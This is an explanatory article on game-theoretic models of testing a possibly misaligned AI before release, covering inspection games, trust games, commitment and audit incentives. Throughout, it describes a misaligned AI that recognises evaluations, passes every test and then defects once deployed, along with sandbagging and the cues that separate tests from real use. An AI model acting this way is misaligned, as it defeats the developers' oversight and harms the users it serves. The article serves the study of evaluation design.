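# Game-theoretic models of testing a possibly misaligned AI before deployment

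## The deployment decision and why ordinary test statistics mislead

Before releasing an AI system, a company usually runs it on a set of tasks and examines the outputs. Game-theoretic models of pre-deployment testing are small mathematical models of the decision whether to release the system after testing. They cover the case in which the AI may be misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with its developer's, and may adapt its behaviour to the tests. Developers can use these models to work out how much they learn from testing, whether testing changes what the AI does after release, and when they should withhold the system.

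Most of these models date from 2023 or later, but they draw on older ideas. Inspection games, typically applied to arms control and tax auditing, describe an inspector who can make a limited number of visits and an inspectee who gains by breaking the rules between visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) generalises these games. Delegation theory in economics studies how much freedom a principal should give an agent with different aims when the principal cannot use payments to align the agent's behaviour with its own aims. The worry about AI comes from work on deceptive alignment, the idea that a misaligned AI would behave well during training and testing in order to be deployed. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) traces the theory back to 2019 and the experimental demonstrations to 2024.

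### The game and its payoffs

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) presents the basic model. A developer has an AI that is either aligned, and wants what the developer wants, or misaligned, and prefers a different, harmful action. The AI knows its own type, but before testing, the developer has only a prior probability, π, that the AI is misaligned.

1. The developer chooses a number of tests, N, and a rule that assigns a probability of deployment to every possible test record.
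2. Chance settles the AI's type, misaligned with probability π.
3. In each test, a simulated run of the task with no effect on the world, the AI either complies (does what the developer wants) or defects (takes the harmful action).
4. The developer applies the rule. If it leads to deployment, the AI meets the task for real and again complies or defects.

| Outcome | Developer | Aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
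|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deployment, AI complies | G | G | −1 |
| Deployment, AI defects | −1 | −1 | R |

G and R are both positive. The developer's loss from a defection is set to 1 to fix the unit, so G = 0.1 means that one defection cancels the gain from ten good deployments. Similarly, R = 3 means that the misaligned AI values defecting three times as much as it dislikes complying. Its payoff from complying, L, is set to −1 here, so it prefers not being deployed to complying. This is a deliberate worst case. Chen and colleagues show that if the AI preferred complying to not being deployed, the developer could get full compliance from both types.

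Every payoff in the table comes from deployment, so a test affects either player's payoff only by influencing the deployment decision. The developer can only deploy the AI or refuse. It cannot fine the AI or remove the harmful action from the AI's options, and it cannot do the task itself because it recognises a good result only after seeing one.

### Deciding without any tests

Suppose the developer runs no tests, or ignores them. An aligned AI will comply once released, and a misaligned one will defect, since R is better for it than −1. Deployment therefore brings G with probability 1 − π and −1 with probability π, which gives an expected value of

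(1 − π)G − π.

Refusing to deploy gives 0, and deploying gives an expected payoff of (1 − π)G − π. The value of blind deployment, which means deciding from the prior alone, is the larger of the two, max{0, (1 − π)G − π}.

Equivalently, the developer deploys when the odds of misalignment, π/(1 − π), are below G. A developer with G = 1 deploys if misalignment is less likely than not. A developer with G = 0.1 deploys only if the odds are below 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%.

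A developer who knew the AI's type would release an aligned AI, refuse a misaligned one, and earn an expected (1 − π)G. At π = 0.5 and G = 1, this is 0.5, compared with a blind value of 0. The difference is the most that testing can be worth if it only reveals the type.

### A thousand clean tests

People usually hope that a long clean record will close that gap. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works through this reasoning for an imaginary coding assistant, which complies by writing secure code or defects by writing code with a vulnerability. The company testing it starts by assuming a 50% chance that it is misaligned. It runs the assistant on 1,000 test tasks and, only if it finds no defection, deploys it and uses it 10,000 times.

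The odds of misalignment after testing equal the starting odds multiplied by a ratio, which is the probability of the test results if the AI is misaligned divided by their probability if it is aligned. An aligned assistant always passes, so the denominator is 1. If a misaligned assistant defects on 1% of tasks, at random and independently each time, it passes one test with probability 0.99 and all thousand with probability 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 0.000043. The odds of misalignment therefore fall from 1:1 to about 1 in 23,000, below the 1 in 20,000 that the paper gives.

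By the odds rule above, a developer could now deploy even if the harm from a defection were about 23,000 times the benefit of a good deployment. If the assistant were misaligned after all and defected in 1% of uses, it would write about 100 vulnerable pieces of code in its 10,000 uses.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumed 1% rate. If the rate is 0.1%, the same clean record leaves odds of about 0.37 to 1, a 27% chance that the assistant is misaligned. If it is 0.01%, the probability falls only from 50% to 47.5%. A tester who worries only about accidents can accept this, because a system that rarely fails in tests will also rarely fail in use, and more tests will give a better estimate of the rate.

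That reassurance depends on the failure rate being the same in testing and in use. The calculation treated the 1% as a fixed property of the assistant, like the defect rate of a batch of light bulbs. But if the assistant is pursuing a goal, it chooses how often to defect, and it can choose a different rate in tests than in use.

### An AI that recognises every test

In game theory, a player's strategy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, for every situation the player can distinguish. A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given the other players' strategies.

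Suppose a misaligned AI always knows whether it is in a test. Test runs have no effect on the world, so defecting in one would gain it nothing and lose it the deployment it wants, while complying has no downside. Its best reply to the company's rule is to comply in all 1,000 tests and defect in all 10,000 real uses.

In this case, an aligned assistant and a misaligned one both pass every test with probability 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1:1 however many tests the company runs. If the company deploys because of the clean record, it faces an even chance of 10,000 vulnerable pieces of code, whereas under the fixed-rate calculation it expected a 1-in-23,000 chance of 100.

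Changing the pass mark does not help. Under any deployment rule, some test record gives the highest probability of deployment, q. Both types want to be deployed and both can produce that record, so both are deployed with probability q. The developer's expected payoff is q times (1 − π)G − π, which cannot exceed the blind value. For example, if the developer deployed only the AIs that failed, both types would fail. Chen and colleagues call the test worthless in this case, and within the model a developer would lose nothing by skipping it.

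The conclusion requires that the AI is strategic, can distinguish testing from deployment, and cares only about what happens in deployment, three conditions that Kovařík and colleagues state together. An AI that also wanted to do harm inside a simulation might reveal this during testing. One that could not tell tests from the real task could not defect without risking exposure. Even when all three conditions hold, tests have one remaining use, which is to show what the AI is able to do. If an assistant writes secure code in a test, a developer worried only about incompetence learns that it can. A poor score does not establish an upper limit on the AI's ability, however, because an AI may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

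The argument requires only that the AI behave as if it were reasoning this way, however training produced that behavior. The AI need not be conscious or have desires in any rich sense.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, a 2026 paper on alignment assessment, explains why testing more widely after a suspicious pass may not help. It describes ordinary testing as a search for errors in which the thing being tested does not adapt to the search. A capable agent can adapt, so wider coverage can leave its misalignment unchanged and only make its failures depend on whatever features still distinguish evaluation from deployment.

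In an everyday example, about 590,000 Volkswagen diesel cars sold in the United States in model years 2009 to 2016 carried software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard in normal driving. The software recognized tests from ordinary cues. The agency's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the barometric pressure.

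The Volkswagen cars would have passed the same laboratory test a thousand times. Ferrara recounts that a team at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. For an AI developer, the equivalent of that road test is deployment itself, which comes too late to inform the decision to release. Somebody installed the Volkswagen software, whereas Ferrara argues that training alone can lead an AI to behave differently under test, and cites measurements in which leading models recognised evaluations at rates above chance.

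### What the players know and who moves first

An information set is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart, so it must act the same way in all of them. After a clean record, the developer's information set includes both an aligned AI and a misaligned one, because the record would look the same for either. The AI in the last example can tell tests from deployment, so they fall into separate information sets and it can plan a different action for each.

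Most of the models try to merge those two sets into one. This requires an AI with imperfect recall, meaning one that lacks information it once had. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, give the example of an AI agent that is tested in simulation and later acts in the real world without knowing how it acted in the simulation. A developer can ensure the AI has no memory of the test by starting every run from the same saved state, but it must also make the test look like the real task, which is harder to be sure of. If both conditions hold, the AI has a single compliance probability, γ, for every run, so it cannot defect more often in deployment without defecting more often in tests. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, had already relied on an AI that cannot tell simulation from reality, in a model where one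 player can give up some payoff to simulate another.

The models predict the players' behaviour using a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the others. For the AI that recognises tests, with G = 1 and π = 0.3, there is an equilibrium in which the developer deploys after a clean record, earning 0.4 on average, and the misaligned AI passes the tests and then defects. The developer knows that misaligned AIs will defect but deploys anyway, because aligned AIs are common enough to make it worthwhile. At π = 0.6 the same plan would earn −0.2 on average, so the developer's best reply is to refuse every AI, whatever its record.

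In this kind of equilibrium, the developer does whatever looks best when the time comes to decide. Sometimes a player does better by committing to a course of action in advance. In a Stackelberg model, named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who published on such models in 1934, a leader makes a commitment of this kind, and a follower sees it and responds. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the advantage of commitment with a small game, in which the first number of each pair is the leader's payoff.

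| | Follower plays Left | Follower plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, Up is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and plays Left, so each gets 1. If the leader can make a binding commitment to Down, the follower switches to Right and the leader gets 2. The leader can get almost 2.5 by committing instead to choose at random, with Down only slightly more likely than Up, because the follower still plays Right. Announcing Down without a binding commitment doesn't change the outcome, because the follower knows the leader would gain 1 by switching to Up.

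Inspectors can also benefit from commitment. In von Stengel's game, an inspector who commits to a randomised schedule of visits does better than one who cannot, and the inspectee obeys the law for as long as inspections remain. The analogy with AI testing is imperfect, since an inspector who arrives at the right time catches a real violation, while a developer sees only how the AI behaves in a test. For the developer, commitment means fixing the number of tests and the deployment rule in advance and keeping to them. It might have to reject an AI that failed one test in a thousand, even when it would expect to gain by deploying it.

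## How often a developer tests when each test is costly

In Chen and colleagues' game, a test costs nothing. Real tests take computing time and the attention of people who can judge the results, so a developer that expects a clean result has a reason to save money by skipping the test. Kovařík and colleagues analyze what happens when the other side can anticipate that the developer might skip it, in their 2023 paper on simulating other players.

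### The trust game

Their main example concerns a user with $100,000 in savings who is considering letting an AI assistant manage the money. The user plays the developer's role, testing the AI and deciding whether to rely on it. The other player is the company that supplies the assistant and decides how it will behave. If the assistant complies, it earns a $50,000 profit, which the user and the company split. If it defects, it pretends to malfunction and siphons off all $150,000 for the company.

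The user can trust the assistant, walk out, or pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and find out what it will do. After the test, the user trusts the assistant if it will comply and walks out if it will defect. The payoffs below are in thousands of dollars, with the user's first.

| | Assistant complies | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| User trusts without a test | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
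| User walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| User tests, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

The test perfectly reveals the action the assistant will take, even if the assistant chooses at random. A test that revealed only the probabilities would lead to different results. The assistant either cannot detect the test or cannot react to it, and the company cannot hand over fake code or change the assistant afterwards. Unlike the developer in Chen and colleagues' model, the user knows exactly what the other side wants.

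If the user had no test, the company would gain by defecting whenever the user might trust it. The user would therefore walk out, and both would get 0.

### Solving for the two rates

Even a perfect test does not guarantee compliance. If the assistant always complied, the user would save $7,000 by trusting it without a test. If the user never tested, the company would do better by defecting, and if the company always defected, the user would walk out. Any equilibrium that includes testing therefore requires both players to randomise, and a player will randomise only between actions that give it the same expected payoff.

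Let d be the probability that the assistant defects. Trusting it without a test gives the user an average payoff of 25(1 − d) − 100d = 25 − 125d, and testing gives 25(1 − d) − 7. The two are equal when 100d = 7, so the assistant must defect 7% of the time for the user to be indifferent between them.

Let s be the probability that the user tests. Otherwise, the user trusts blindly. A company whose assistant complies gets 25 whether or not the user tests. A company whose assistant defects gets 150 if the user doesn't test and nothing if the user does, for an average of 150(1 − s). The two payoffs are equal when 1 − s = 1/6, so the user must test 5/6 of the time.

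The user's expected payoff is 25 − 125 × 0.07 = 16.25, and the company's is 25. Both are better off than without the test, though the user still trusts a defecting assistant, and loses $100,000, in about 1.2% of dealings (7% times 1/6). The user faces the same odds whether a company chooses at random to supply a defecting assistant 7% of the time or 7% of the companies it might deal with always supply one.

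In another equilibrium, the company defects with a probability of at least 72% and the user, expecting this, leaves without testing. If the company defected less often, the chance of finding a compliant assistant, worth 25 to the user, would outweigh the 7 the user loses by testing. Both players get 0, as they would if there were no test, and the model does not determine which of the two equilibria they will reach.

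### Why cheaper tests do not lead to more testing

If a test costs c instead of 7, the first condition becomes 100d = c. The second does not change, because c does not appear in the company's payoffs.

| Cost of a test | Defection rate | Testing rate | User's payoff | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5/6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 14 | 14% | 5/6 | 7.5 | 25 |
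| 20 | 20% | 5/6 | 0 | 25 |

When tests get cheaper, the user keeps testing at the same rate and the company defects less often. If the user tested more than 5/6 of the time, the company would always comply, and the user would then have no reason to test. Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In any game of this kind, an equilibrium can change abruptly at only a finite number of testing costs. Between those costs, the tester's strategy stays constant while the other player's changes linearly with the cost.

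They also prove that whenever a player tests sometimes but not always, the value of the information from a test equals its cost. This value is the user's expected payoff if it sees the assistant's action before choosing, minus its best expected payoff if it chooses without seeing the action, with the cost of the test left out of both. When the defection rate d is below 20%, the user's best choice without a test is to trust, and a test saves it 100 in a fraction d of cases. The value is therefore 100d, which equals the test's cost of 7 when d is 7%.

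A user who tests therefore does no better on average than one who trusts the same company blindly. The user gets 16.25 instead of the 0 they would get if no test were available, and this gain comes entirely from the company's response to the risk of being tested.

The equilibrium disappears when a test costs more than 20. If the defection rate d is above 20%, the user's best choice without a test is to walk out, so a test is valuable only because it may reveal a compliant assistant. The test is then worth 25(1 − d), which falls as d rises. The value of a test therefore peaks at 20, when d is 20%, and a test that costs more is not worth running at any defection rate. The user never tests, and both players again get 0.

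The company has a strong interest in getting the cost of a test below 20, because its payoff then jumps from 0 to 25. In the example, it does this by sharing part of the assistant's source code. It gains nothing from lowering the cost further, because the user gets all of the extra saving.

### The temptation to skip the test

The user could do better if it could commit to testing just over 5/6 of the time. Defecting would then bring the company slightly less than 25, so the assistant would always comply. The user would pay for a test about 5/6 of the time and get about 25 − 5.83 = 19.17, compared with 16.25 in the equilibrium.

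This arrangement fails without a binding commitment. Every test comes back clean, and the user can save $7,000 each time by skipping the test. The company can foresee this, so the user cannot convince it with an announcement alone. An AI developer whose last ten models all passed an expensive test has a similar incentive to skip the test for the eleventh.

A commitment to test every time would give the user a payoff of 18, a little less than the randomised commitment, but outsiders could check it more easily. If the user has promised to test five times in six, a single skipped test does not show that it has broken the promise.

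A subsidy would also work. Kovařík and colleagues show that a user who makes even a small profit on each test will always test, and the company's best reply is then to comply. A regulator could create that profit by paying the user slightly more than $7,000 per test. The user and the company would each get about $25,000. Their combined payoff, minus the cost of the test, would be $43,000, compared with $41,250 in the equilibrium without a subsidy. The subsidy would also eliminate the equilibrium in which the user walks out.

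Real testers usually have some limited power to commit. *Open Problems*, a web page of research questions about the limits of AI evaluation, lists regulation, reputation and contracts as sources of this power. Under bounded commitment, a player keeps a promise as long as breaking it would gain the player less than some amount x. In the trust game without tests, the company would have to promise compliance. That promise would be very hard to believe, because the company would gain 125 by breaking it (150 instead of 25). With tests, the user only has to promise to test, and an ordinary contract could enforce that promise because the user would save only 7 by not testing.

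If this is right, equilibrium analysis makes testing look less useful than it is, because it assumes nobody can resist even a small temptation. But *Open Problems* works the idea out only for the trust game, and reports failed attempts to extend it to other games. The natural approach is a Stackelberg model in which the leader's commitment holds only up to a limit, but this leaves out the interesting cases, where both players can make limited commitments. Nobody yet has a general account of when testing reduces the commitment the players need.

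A developer's temptation to save on tests is different when it pays for each test separately and can stop after any of them.

### Higher penalties and fewer inspections

The same reasoning appears in inspection games, where the inspector can usually punish a violation as well as discover it. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply it to two AI models in training. One, the solver, answers questions and gains something by giving a persuasive wrong answer. The other, the auditor, decides whether to send the answer for a costly check. The equilibrium rates are

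audit rate = solver's gain from misbehaving ÷ (reward for passing − reward for failing an audit),

compliance rate = (auditor's reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

Suppose the solver gains 1 by misbehaving and loses 4 if an audit exposes it. The auditor gains 10 for a catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses nothing extra for a false alarm. The auditor then audits 25% of answers, and the solver complies 90% of the time. If the solver's loss doubles to 8, the audit rate halves to 12.5%, but the solver still complies 90% of the time because compliance depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Halving the auditor's loss per audit would raise compliance to 95%.

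Researchers on inspection games call this the paradox of penalties. It also appears in the trust game if the company pays a fine when a test exposes a defecting assistant. With a fine of 100, the company's payoff from defecting is 150(1 − s) − 100s, and the user needs to test only half the time to keep the company indifferent. The defection rate stays at 7% and the user's payoff at 16.25. The user spends less on tests but trusts a defecting assistant in 3.5% of dealings instead of 1.2%.

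The paradox arises only if the inspector cannot commit to a testing rate. If the user in the trust game can commit, the fine helps, because testing just over half the time is then enough for full compliance, and the user gets about 21.5 instead of 19.17. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) reach a similar result in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* for an auditor that checks claims for benefits or credit and announces binding audit probabilities in advance. Higher penalties or cheaper audits can then only help the auditor, even if the claimants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for it.

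According to earlier work that Agarwal and colleagues review, an inspector that cannot commit to inspecting can restore commitment by handing the monitoring to a supervisor with its own rewards. A supervisor who earns money by finding violations has no reason to save on inspections, but may collude with the party under inspection.

In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, people inspect less when the punishment is higher, as the theory predicts. But offenders react to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts, so higher penalties deter them to some extent.

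Language models also depart from equilibrium in a similar way. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, play a game in which one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by avoiding a match. Foster then raised the first player's prize for matching on one of the two options. In equilibrium, the first player should still choose that option half the time, and only the second player's choices should shift. With the largest prize, the models chose that option in 95% to 99.7% of replies when they played the first player and reasoned step by step. People chose it 96% of the time in an earlier experiment with the same game.

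If a company in the trust game behaved like this, it would defect more often when it stood to take 300 instead of 150. In equilibrium, its defection rate would stay at 7% and the user would instead test more often, 11/12 of the time. Similarly, a tester that responded to its own payoffs would test more when tests became cheaper. Foster gave the models single, hypothetical choices, none of which involved testing. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the actual rates would be, but it is a reason not to treat 7% and 5/6 as forecasts.

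Agarwal and colleagues also note that AI systems that learn by small adjustments, as the solver and auditor do, need not settle at a mixed equilibrium and may go round in cycles. They therefore let a controller keep changing the two models' rewards during training on programming problems. The share of wrong answers that the solver submitted fell from about 62% to 29%, while it stayed near 60% under fixed rewards. These results come from one training run for each method, and they are better evidence about how to design rewards than about whether the predicted audit rates are right.

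### When the ability to test does harm

The trust game is an example of what Kovařík and colleagues call a generalised trust game. In such a game, if the AI's side could publicly commit to one action, both players would do strictly better than in any equilibrium without tests. They prove that if the cost of each test is low enough, the game has an equilibrium with testing that both players strictly prefer to every equilibrium without it. The proof assumes that whenever two replies are equally good for the tester, they are also equally good for the other player.

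In other games, simulating the other player may help only one side. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, it can never help the simulated player. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a game in which one player guesses a number the other has chosen, and the loser pays the winner 1. If the opponent picks from ten numbers, the guesser loses 0.8 on average, but with a free simulation the guesser wins 1 every time.

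More surprisingly, free simulation can hurt the player who has it. One of their examples changes Conitzer's game above so that the follower gets 2 instead of 1 when the leader plays Up and the follower plays Left. Without simulation, they choose those actions, and the leader gets 1. Letting the follower simulate the leader for free creates a second equilibrium, in which the leader plays Down because it expects the follower to simulate and reply with Right. The leader then gets 2 and the follower only 1. The follower's ability to simulate has given the leader the advantage of moving first. If somebody paid the follower to simulate, the first equilibrium, which the follower prefers, would disappear.

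The ability to simulate a partner can leave both sides worse off when cooperation depends on privacy. Suppose two partners can each earn 100 from a startup, after which the first locks its share behind a four-letter password. The second doesn't try to steal the money, because there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess leads to jail. But if simulating the first partner cost less than 100, the second would do so, learn the password and take the money. The first would foresee this and refuse to join the startup, so neither would earn anything.

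The best cost of simulation may even lie between zero and a prohibitive level. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which one player can choose between a joint project like this one and a guessing game rigged in its favour. The other player needs simulation as protection against the rigged game but could also use it to steal. If simulation is free or prohibitively costly, both players end up with 0. At a cost of 101, simulating only to steal is not worthwhile, and in one equilibrium the players get about 75 and 100.

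No fast general method is likely to exist for telling which kind of game one is in. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary games, it is co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game. But for games without coincidentally equal payoffs, one can find all the equilibria quickly if simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly.

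The trust game does not fit Chen and colleagues' misaligned AI, which would rather not be deployed than comply. In the trust game, the company earns 25 when its assistant complies and 0 when the user walks out, so the risk of a test can make complying worthwhile. The misaligned AI always defects when it faces a perfect test of the kind used here, because defecting brings it 0 if the developer tests and R if the developer deploys it without testing.

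The developer then gains nothing by randomising. With G = 1 and an even chance of misalignment, learning the AI's type is worth 0.5 to the developer, so it should test every AI if a test costs less than 0.5 and none if a test costs more. The cost does determine how often this developer tests, because testing can identify a misaligned AI but cannot induce it to comply.

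## What a test reveals when the AI acts at random

The test in the trust game reveals even the assistant's random choices, but a real AI system may use random numbers that a tester cannot predict. By studying its code, the tester might learn that it defects 10% of the time, but not whether it will defect this time. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) analyses tests that reveal only these probabilities. In the simplest trust game, such a test benefits neither side, however little it costs, but it can help if the user also has a safer way to use the AI.

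Suppose you play rock-paper-scissors against an AI that picks each move with probability 1/3, using its own random number generator. A test that reveals the move it is about to make lets you win every round, but a test that reveals only the probabilities doesn't help, because each of your moves is equally likely to win.

Suppose instead that your opponent has three simpler AIs, which always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, and picks one at random to send. The odds of each move are still 1/3, but you can now win the round with either kind of test, because your opponent made the random choice before the test. A tester who learns only probabilities can therefore find out which AI a company has supplied, but cannot predict that AI's own random choices.

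### Why the user stops testing

The new trust game differs from the earlier one only in its numbers. The two sides now split a profit of $40,000 if the assistant complies, but if it defects, the company takes the user's $100,000. Payoffs are again in thousands of dollars, and a test costs 2.

| | Assistant complies | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| User trusts | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| User walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

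If the test revealed the assistant's action, as in Kovařík and colleagues' earlier model, there would be an equilibrium in which the user gets 17.6 and the company gets 20. A test that reveals only the probability of compliance, p, leads to a different outcome.

1. After testing, the user gets 20p − 100(1 − p) on average by trusting the assistant, and 0 by walking out. Trusting is better whenever p is above 100/120, or 83.3%.
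2. The company gets 20p + 100(1 − p) from a user who tests and then trusts. This is 20 if the assistant always complies and 33.3 if it complies 83.3% of the time, so the company supplies an assistant that complies just often enough.
3. Trusting that assistant earns the user almost nothing. To recover the cost of the test as well, the user would need a compliance rate of at least 102/120, or 85%. But by the time the user sees the result, the 2 is a sunk cost: it is gone whether the user trusts or walks out, so it cannot affect the choice between them.
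4. The user can foresee all this. Testing leads to a loss of about 2, so the user doesn't test.
5. Without a test, the company does best with an assistant that always defects, and the user walks out. Both sides get 0.

The company cannot keep the user testing by sometimes supplying an assistant that defects, as it did in the earlier trust game. Here, the only assistants worth supplying to a user who might test are one at the 83.3% threshold and one that always defects. The user gains nothing by trusting the first and walks away from the second, so the test is worth 0 whatever the mix, and cutting its price from $2,000 to $2 would make no difference.

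Paying the user to test no longer solves the problem either. If a subsidy gave the user a small profit on each test, the user would always test, and the company would respond with the 83.3% assistant. The company would get 33.3, and the user would get only that small profit. Kovařík and colleagues also doubt that a subsidy would work as intended, because the user would be tempted to test carelessly and keep some of the money.

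A user who could make binding commitments would have to commit to a rule for rejecting assistants as well as to testing them. If the user promises to test every assistant and reject any that might defect, the company does best by supplying one that always complies, and the user gets a payoff of 18. But keeping the promise would mean rejecting an assistant that complies 95% of the time, even though trusting it would give the user 14.

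### An older result about paying to look

Economists had already found that the value of observing an opponent can depend on what is observable. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) compares two kinds of competition in which one side moves first and the other can pay to observe its move. In the first, the second mover can observe only effort, such as how much a rival lobbying group has spent. Because the rival has a single best level of spending, the second group can work it out without looking and never pays even a tiny amount to check. The rival then loses any advantage from moving first.

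In the second kind of competition, the second mover observes a result that also depends on luck. A long jumper can see how far a rival has jumped but could not have predicted the distance, so the jumper will look if doing so takes little enough effort. The assistant's compliance rate is like the lobbying group's spending, because the user can predict it from the company's incentives, while the assistant's action is like the length of the jump.

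Both arguments require the company to know the user's threshold and set the assistant's compliance rate to match it. A misaligned AI that knew how much risk its developer would accept might be able to match its own compliance rate to that level. But if the rate were an unintended result of training, it could be well above or below 83.3%, and a cheap test would be worth buying.

Morgan and Vardy (2013) find something similar in standard economic games. A small cost of observation removes the first mover's advantage if everyone is fully rational, but the advantage returns if players merely choose better options more often than worse ones. They did not study AI testing, but a company that sometimes missed the threshold by mistake would give the user a reason to look, so testing may collapse completely only because the model assumes players never make mistakes.

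### A safer way to use the AI

Kovařík and colleagues next give the user a third option, partial trust. In their example, the user secretly registers the business in a place with higher taxes but safer banks. This halves the profit if the assistant complies but cuts the loss by three quarters if it defects. The assistant cannot tell whether the user has trusted it fully or partially.

| | Assistant complies | Assistant defects |
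|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| User walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Full trust is worth 120p − 100 to the user, and partial trust is worth 35p − 25. The two are equal at p = 75/85, or about 88.2%. Above that rate, a user who has tested the assistant trusts it fully. Between 71.4% and 88.2%, the user trusts it partially, and below 71.4% the user walks out.

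The company now has a reason to keep compliance from falling below 88.2%. If the user tests and finds that rate, the company's payoff is 29.4 on average. At a slightly lower rate, the user would switch to partial trust, and the company's payoff would fall to about 11.8. Letting compliance fall further, to 71.4%, would raise the payoff only to 14.3.

Trusting an assistant that complies 88.2% of the time is worth 5.9 to the user, more than the cost of the test. But if every assistant complied at that rate, the user could get the same 5.9 from partial trust without testing, and the company could then exploit the user with an assistant that always defected. In equilibrium, therefore, both sides randomise, as they did when the test revealed the action.

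Suppose that with probability q the company supplies an assistant that always defects, and otherwise it supplies the 88.2% assistant. Compared with giving partial trust without testing, a test saves the user 25 if the assistant always defects and nothing otherwise. The user is indifferent between the two options when the expected saving, 25q, equals the 2 given up to run the test, so q is 8%.

Suppose the user tests with probability s and otherwise gives partial trust without testing. An assistant that always defects earns the company 25(1 − s), because a user who tests it leaves. The 88.2% assistant earns the company 29.4s + 11.8(1 − s). The two payoffs are equal when s = 9/29, or about 31%.

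The user gets about 3.41 on average and the company about 17.24, so both do better than the 0 they would get without a test. The user still takes a considerable risk. In about 3% of dealings, the user tests the assistant, trusts it fully and loses $100,000. In another 13%, the user trusts it partially without a test and loses $25,000.

When the test is cheaper, the company supplies fewer assistants that always defect, which helps the user, as in the earlier trust game. If the test costs 1, the share of these assistants falls to 4% and the user's payoff rises to about 4.65, while the user's testing rate and the company's payoff stay the same. However little the test costs, the user's payoff in this equilibrium stays below 5.9, because even the better assistant defects almost 12% of the time. If the test costs more than about 4.76, the user would lose money in this equilibrium and walks out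 instead.

The players may not reach this outcome even when the test costs little. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if a costly test reveals only the probabilities of the AI's actions, every equilibrium of the game without tests remains an equilibrium when the test is added. For example, if the company always defects and the user always walks out, neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

### What makes partial trust work

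For testing to be useful, partial trust has to reduce the user's possible loss by a larger proportion than the possible gain. In the example, it cuts the loss from 100 to 25 and the gain from 20 to 10. If partial trust only meant using the AI on a smaller scale, with every payoff halved to 10 each for compliance and −50 and 50 for defection, the user would switch from full trust to partial trust and from partial trust to walking out at the same compliance rate, 83.3%. The company would aim for that rate, and testing would again be worthless.

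Kovařík and colleagues prove that a cheap test can then benefit both sides in a class of such games, if the company values full trust enough. Otherwise, the company might prefer to accept less compliance and less trust.

The assistant must also be unable to tell how much the user trusts it. If it could, the company could supply one that always defected under partial trust and complied 83.3% of the time under full trust. The user would then lose 25 under partial trust and gain nothing on average under full trust, so a test would have no value. An AI that could read its own permissions, for example, might be able to tell partial trust from full trust.

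This is an instance of a general theorem. If the simulated player sees the other player's move before acting, a test that reveals only probabilities cannot create an equilibrium that is better for both players. The theorem assumes the simulated player never chooses a response when another would be better for both. It also covers the simple trust game, because the assistant's choice matters only if the user has trusted it.

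### Coordination, passwords and the general case

Such a test can also help when two parties need to coordinate as well as trust each other. In one of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, a user and a company must both choose the same project out of two, but they prefer different ones. Once a project starts, the company is tempted to defect, and it loses 99 if the user walks out. Without a test, neither starts a project and each gets 1.

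If a test is cheap, there is an equilibrium in which the company usually chooses the user's favourite project but sometimes its own, and supplies an assistant that complies about 91% of the time. The test is worth buying because it reveals which project the company has chosen. The user's payoff is almost 10 and the company's is about 22. Cooperation would collapse if the company chose its own favourite too often. The user would then always test, the company would respond by always choosing its favourite, and the user would stop testing because the test would no longer reveal anything new.

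Revealing less can be an advantage. In the earlier startup example, a test that reveals only probabilities would show that the password is random. That wouldn't help a thief, so the partners could still go into business. Kovařík and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that in some games this weaker test helps both players, while a test that reveals the action does not.

There is probably no simple rule for telling whether the weaker test helps in a given game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving it in every game would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. This is true whether "helps" means that both players gain, one particular player gains, or their combined payoff rises.

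The proof starts from a puzzle about networks. Given two groups of people, can you pick k from each so that everyone picked from one group knows everyone picked from the other? The proof turns the network into a game in which the players can get 1 each without a test only if the answer is yes. With a test, they can always get about that much, so to know whether the test helps, you have to solve the puzzle. The result concerns arbitrary games, and small ones like the trust games above are still easy to solve by hand.

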